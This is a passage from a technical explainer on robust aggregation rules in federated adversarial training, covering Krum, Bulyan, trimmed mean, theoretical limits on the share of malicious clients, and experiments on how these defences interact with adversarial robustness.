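- Krum keeps one client's entire update. It adds up each update's squared distances to its K − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. Here each value has two such neighbours, and the value 2 wins with a total of 1 + 1 = 2.
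- Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to select K − 2f updates, then combines them with a form of trimmed mean.

The trimmed mean and Krum need a value for f, although the server doesn't know how many clients are malicious. If the five values are 1, 2, 3, 100 and 100 and the server still assumes f = 1, the trimmed mean is 35.

Some servers make the honest updates more alike before aggregating them. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing these defences, calls this step pre-aggregation. One method, nearest neighbour mixing (NNM), replaces each update with the average of the K − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the original example, each honest value becomes 2.75 and the 100 becomes 27.5. The median is then 2.75, which equals the average of the honest values.

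### Honest clients that look malicious

Now suppose the client that sent 100 is honest and is the only one with many images of a rare class. The correct average is then 22.2, and the median, trimmed mean and Krum all give results far from it. The five numbers are the same as before, so no rule that uses only these numbers can distinguish the two cases. If this happens in every round, the global model may never learn the rare class properly, or never become robust on it.

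Qi and colleagues saw this overlap when they adversarially fine-tuned vision transformers. Fifteen clients had skewed data, and one of them trained on wrong labels. After ten epochs of local training, they reduced each client's adapters to three dimensions and plotted them. Some honest clients had drifted away from the others, and the malicious client overlapped with some of them.

Averaging only the clients that lay close together gave higher natural and robust accuracy than averaging all 15. But these accuracies were means over all clients, which can hide a loss for the honest clients that the server left out. Qi and colleagues also warn that dropping drifted models can discard useful knowledge about those clients' data.

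### How many malicious clients are too many

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure the quality of a rule F with a single number, κ. The rule is (f, κ)-robust if

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_K)-\bar x_S\|^2\;\le\;\kappa\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

for all updates $x_1,\dots,x_K$ and every group S of K − f clients, where $\bar x_S$ is the average update in S. The condition covers every such group because any of them might be the honest one. The right-hand side is κ times the variance within the group, so the rule may make a larger error when honest clients differ more.

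In the example, if the honest values are 1, 2, 3 and 5, their variance is 2.19 and the median's squared error is 0.06. If they are 2, 3, 5 and 100, the variance is 1,753 and the squared error is 600, so the median's κ must be at least 0.34. No rule can do much better, because the lowest possible κ is f/(K − 2f), which is 1/3 here.

To bound the differences between honest clients, Allouah and colleagues use (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity. Applied to robust losses, it requires

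$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H}\|\nabla\rho_k(\theta)-\nabla\rho_H(\theta)\|^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\,\|\nabla\rho_H(\theta)\|^2$$

at all weights θ. Here H is the set of honest clients and $\rho_H$ is their average robust loss. G covers the disagreement that remains where the average gradient is zero, and B limits how fast disagreement can grow as the average gradient gets larger.

For smooth, μ-strongly convex average losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error of ν for every problem with given G and B unless

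$$\frac{f}{K}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nu\;\ge\;\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{K-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

The error ν is the honest clients' average loss minus its lowest possible value. The table shows how quickly the limit tightens as B grows.

| B² | Malicious share must stay below | Minimum error with 9% malicious clients, in units of G²/(8μ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one half | 0.11 |
| 2 | one quarter | 0.14 |
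| 8 | one tenth | 0.90 |

An example with four clients shows where the limit comes from. Client 1 has a steep loss with its minimum at 0, client 2 has an equally steep loss with its minimum at z, and the other two have almost flat losses. Either client 1 or client 2 is malicious. The best model is near 0 if client 1 is honest and near z if client 2 is honest. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any model it returns is off by at least about z/2 in one of them, and z can be arbitrarily large.

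In this example, the honest clients' gradients are g, 0 and 0. Their mean is g/3 and their variance is 2g²/9, twice the square of the mean, so B² = 2. One client in four is malicious, which is the limit for B² = 2.

Allouah and colleagues also prove that gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule works if κB² is below 1. The average squared gradient over T rounds then falls to at most

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

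plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. With the lowest possible κ, the condition κB² < 1 is the same as keeping the malicious share below 1/(2 + B²). For the trimmed mean, κ shrinks roughly in proportion to the malicious share. For the median it doesn't, so a large B can invalidate the guarantee even with very few malicious clients. This result covers smooth losses and one exact gradient step per round. Plain FAT usually takes several steps, and its robust loss has kinks.

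The limit also appears in ordinary training. Allouah and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit, and between one and nine malicious clients. They combined NNM in turn with the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median. All four combinations failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

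### Does adversarial training lower the limit?

If adversarial training makes honest clients' gradients differ more, it could raise B and so lower the share of malicious clients that a server can tolerate. This is an inference, and nobody seems to have measured B for adversarially trained clients.

The best evidence for it is indirect. As described earlier, Zhu and colleagues found that clients' weights ended up further apart as ε grew. Doubling the distance quadruples the variance, so an (f, κ)-robust rule applied to those weights could make four times the squared error. However, B compares gradients at the same weights, while these distances also include client drift over many local steps.

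The inference also fails in the earlier example with one weight and two clients. The smallest usable B² depends on the losses far from their minima. There, the clients' curvatures are 1 and 4 without an attack, and 2.25 and 6.25 with ε = 0.5. The attack makes the curvatures more alike in relative terms, so the smallest usable B² falls from 0.36 to 0.22. Between the two minima, however, the attack makes the curvatures less alike. Adversarial training could therefore raise G, B or both, depending on the data.

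More data per round can reduce B, at least for regression. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, study clients that each have their own true linear model and draw τ new examples in every round. The clients' gradients differ because of their true models, label noise, and chance differences between their samples. Only the effect of the chance differences grows with distance from the best model, and it shrinks as τ increases, so B² is of order 1/τ.

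If fewer than half the clients are malicious and each round has enough new examples, the condition κB² < 1 no longer limits which rules a server can use. An error proportional to κ and to the differences between the clients' true models remains, however large τ is. This is consistent with the limit of Allouah and colleagues, which applies to the hardest problem with a given B. Toso and colleagues show that some regression problems have a small B.

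"Adversarially robust" in the paper's title refers to malicious clients. The clients don't train on adversarial examples, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for federated adversarial training (FAT). The analysis assumes that inputs have the same covariance on every client, which gives the clients' losses the same curvature when data are unlimited. In FAT, the attack perturbs the inputs, which can make the curvature differ between clients.

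If two clients both have x = 1, with labels 2 and 0.5, their gradients without an attack differ by 1.5 at every weight. An attack with ε = 0.5 raises the difference to as much as 4.25, when w is just below 2. This example has no sampling noise, so drawing more data wouldn't help. B can stay at zero, but G² has to rise about eightfold, from 0.56 to 4.5. FAT clients also usually reuse the same images for many epochs, whereas the theorem requires new examples in every round.

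### Experiments that combine both kinds of protection

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggested in 2019 that combining robust aggregation with adversarial training might protect against attacks during and after training. Zizzo and colleagues tested this in 2020 with the 51 equal clients described earlier, which sent an update after every batch. They used as many malicious clients as each aggregation rule is designed to withstand. The table gives robust accuracy, with natural accuracy in brackets.

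| Accuracy (%) | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, malicious clients | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.92 (99.09) | not reported | 69.41 (88.67) | not reported |
| Trimmed mean (24 malicious) | 92.82 (99.03) | 46.20 (93.98) | 69.07 (85.07) | 50.54 (70.02) |
| Bulyan (12 malicious) | 92.71 (99.06) | 79.01 (96.57) | 69.97 (88.94) | 60.09 (78.09) |
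| Krum (24 malicious) | 81.82 (97.41) | 0.29 (88.42) | 70.02 (85.49) | 4.19 (77.33) |

Without malicious clients, the trimmed mean and Bulyan had almost no effect on robust accuracy. This was an easy test, because clients that train on only one batch between averaging rounds should send similar updates.

The malicious clients attacked the trimmed mean and Bulyan with updates that stayed within the normal spread of honest ones. With the trimmed mean on MNIST, robust accuracy fell by half while natural accuracy fell by only five points. A server that checked only natural accuracy could miss most of the damage. The table reports the trimmed mean's peak robust accuracy on MNIST, 46.20%, but accuracy dropped quickly after that peak.

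The result for Krum is more worrying because malicious clients got it to select a model that only appeared robust. The model had 81.99% accuracy under standard PGD on MNIST, but its training had masked the gradients that the attack relies on. When Zizzo and colleagues corrected for this, its accuracy fell to 0.29%. Under attacks computed on another model, its accuracy was 12.64%. Krum selects a single client's update, so a successful attacker controls the whole model for that round. The same attack failed against the trimmed mean and Bulyan.

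Bulyan faced half as many malicious clients as the other rules in Zizzo and colleagues' tests, so their conclusion that only Bulyan offered meaningful protection doesn't show that it is the better rule. The theoretical limit requires B² to be below 0.125 when 24 of 51 clients are malicious, but only below 2.25 when 12 are. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to neural networks, but it suggests that the trimmed mean and Krum were tested under much harder conditions.

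Uneven adversarial training can reduce robustness even when every client is honest. In *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2023) compared two runs with 40 clients on CIFAR-10. In one run, every client perturbed 40% of its data. In the other, only 15 clients could make adversarial examples, but the total number of such examples stayed about the same. Robustness was 14% lower in the uneven run with trimmed-mean aggregation and 20% lower with median aggregation.

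This fits how the median works. When 25 of 40 clients train only on clean images, the middle value for each weight will often come from one of those 25. Still, the rules may not cause the whole drop, because plain averaging also loses robustness when only some clients train adversarially.

Aldahdooh and colleagues report that Lee also found, in the 2024 paper *Adaptive selection of loss function for federated learning clients under adversarial attacks*, that defences against malicious clients substantially reduced adversarial robustness in FAT. They don't say how large the reduction was or which conditions produced it.

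Lorica, a 2025 personalised adapter method, tries to avoid discarding honest outliers by comparing each client only with similar ones. The server groups clients whose adapters are close together, finds the median of each group, and drops any client that is unusually far from the median by its group's standards. A client with unusual data can pass this test if other clients have similar data, but several malicious clients could also pass if they end up in a group of their own.

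Qi and colleagues tested Lorica with 15 clients, 5–15% of them malicious, so only one or two. Lorica was more accurate and more robust than their earlier method, Sylva, combined with either the median or the trimmed mean, and its lead grew with the malicious share. Lorica also beat Sylva without malicious clients, by 2.5 points under PGD on CIFAR-10, so part of its lead doesn't come from resisting them. The data skew was mild, so honest outliers were probably less of a problem than they would be with more uneven data.

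Lorica's convergence theorem assumes that the filtered average equals the honest clients' average in expectation. A defence against malicious clients would need to establish this, so the theorem doesn't show whether the filter works.

### Weights based on what clients report

Slack weighting gives a higher weight to clients with low adversarial loss, but clients report their own losses. A dishonest client can report a loss of zero in every round and always receive the higher weight.

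FedAvg has a similar weakness, because it weights clients by how much data they report holding. If one of five clients claims ten times as much data as each of the others, it gets 71% of the weight. Under plain averaging, a malicious client can do unlimited damage with any weight above zero, so the extra weight matters most when the server limits the size of each update.

FedWAvg weights each client by the drift in its last layer, so it doesn't rely on self-reported losses. But it never excludes a client, and Aldahdooh and colleagues say that it isn't a defence against malicious clients. Because it ignores every other layer, a harmful update can receive a high weight if its last layer looks normal.

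A server with its own data could measure the losses itself. *FedGreed* (2025) does this for ordinary federated learning by evaluating each client's update on a trusted dataset, without needing to know how many clients are malicious. In FAT, the server would have to attack every client's model in every round to measure its adversarial loss. A weak attack could fail because of hidden gradients, as PGD did in the Krum experiment. The trusted data would also have to include the rare classes and kinds of image that honest clients hold, or the server could again mistake those clients for malicious ones.
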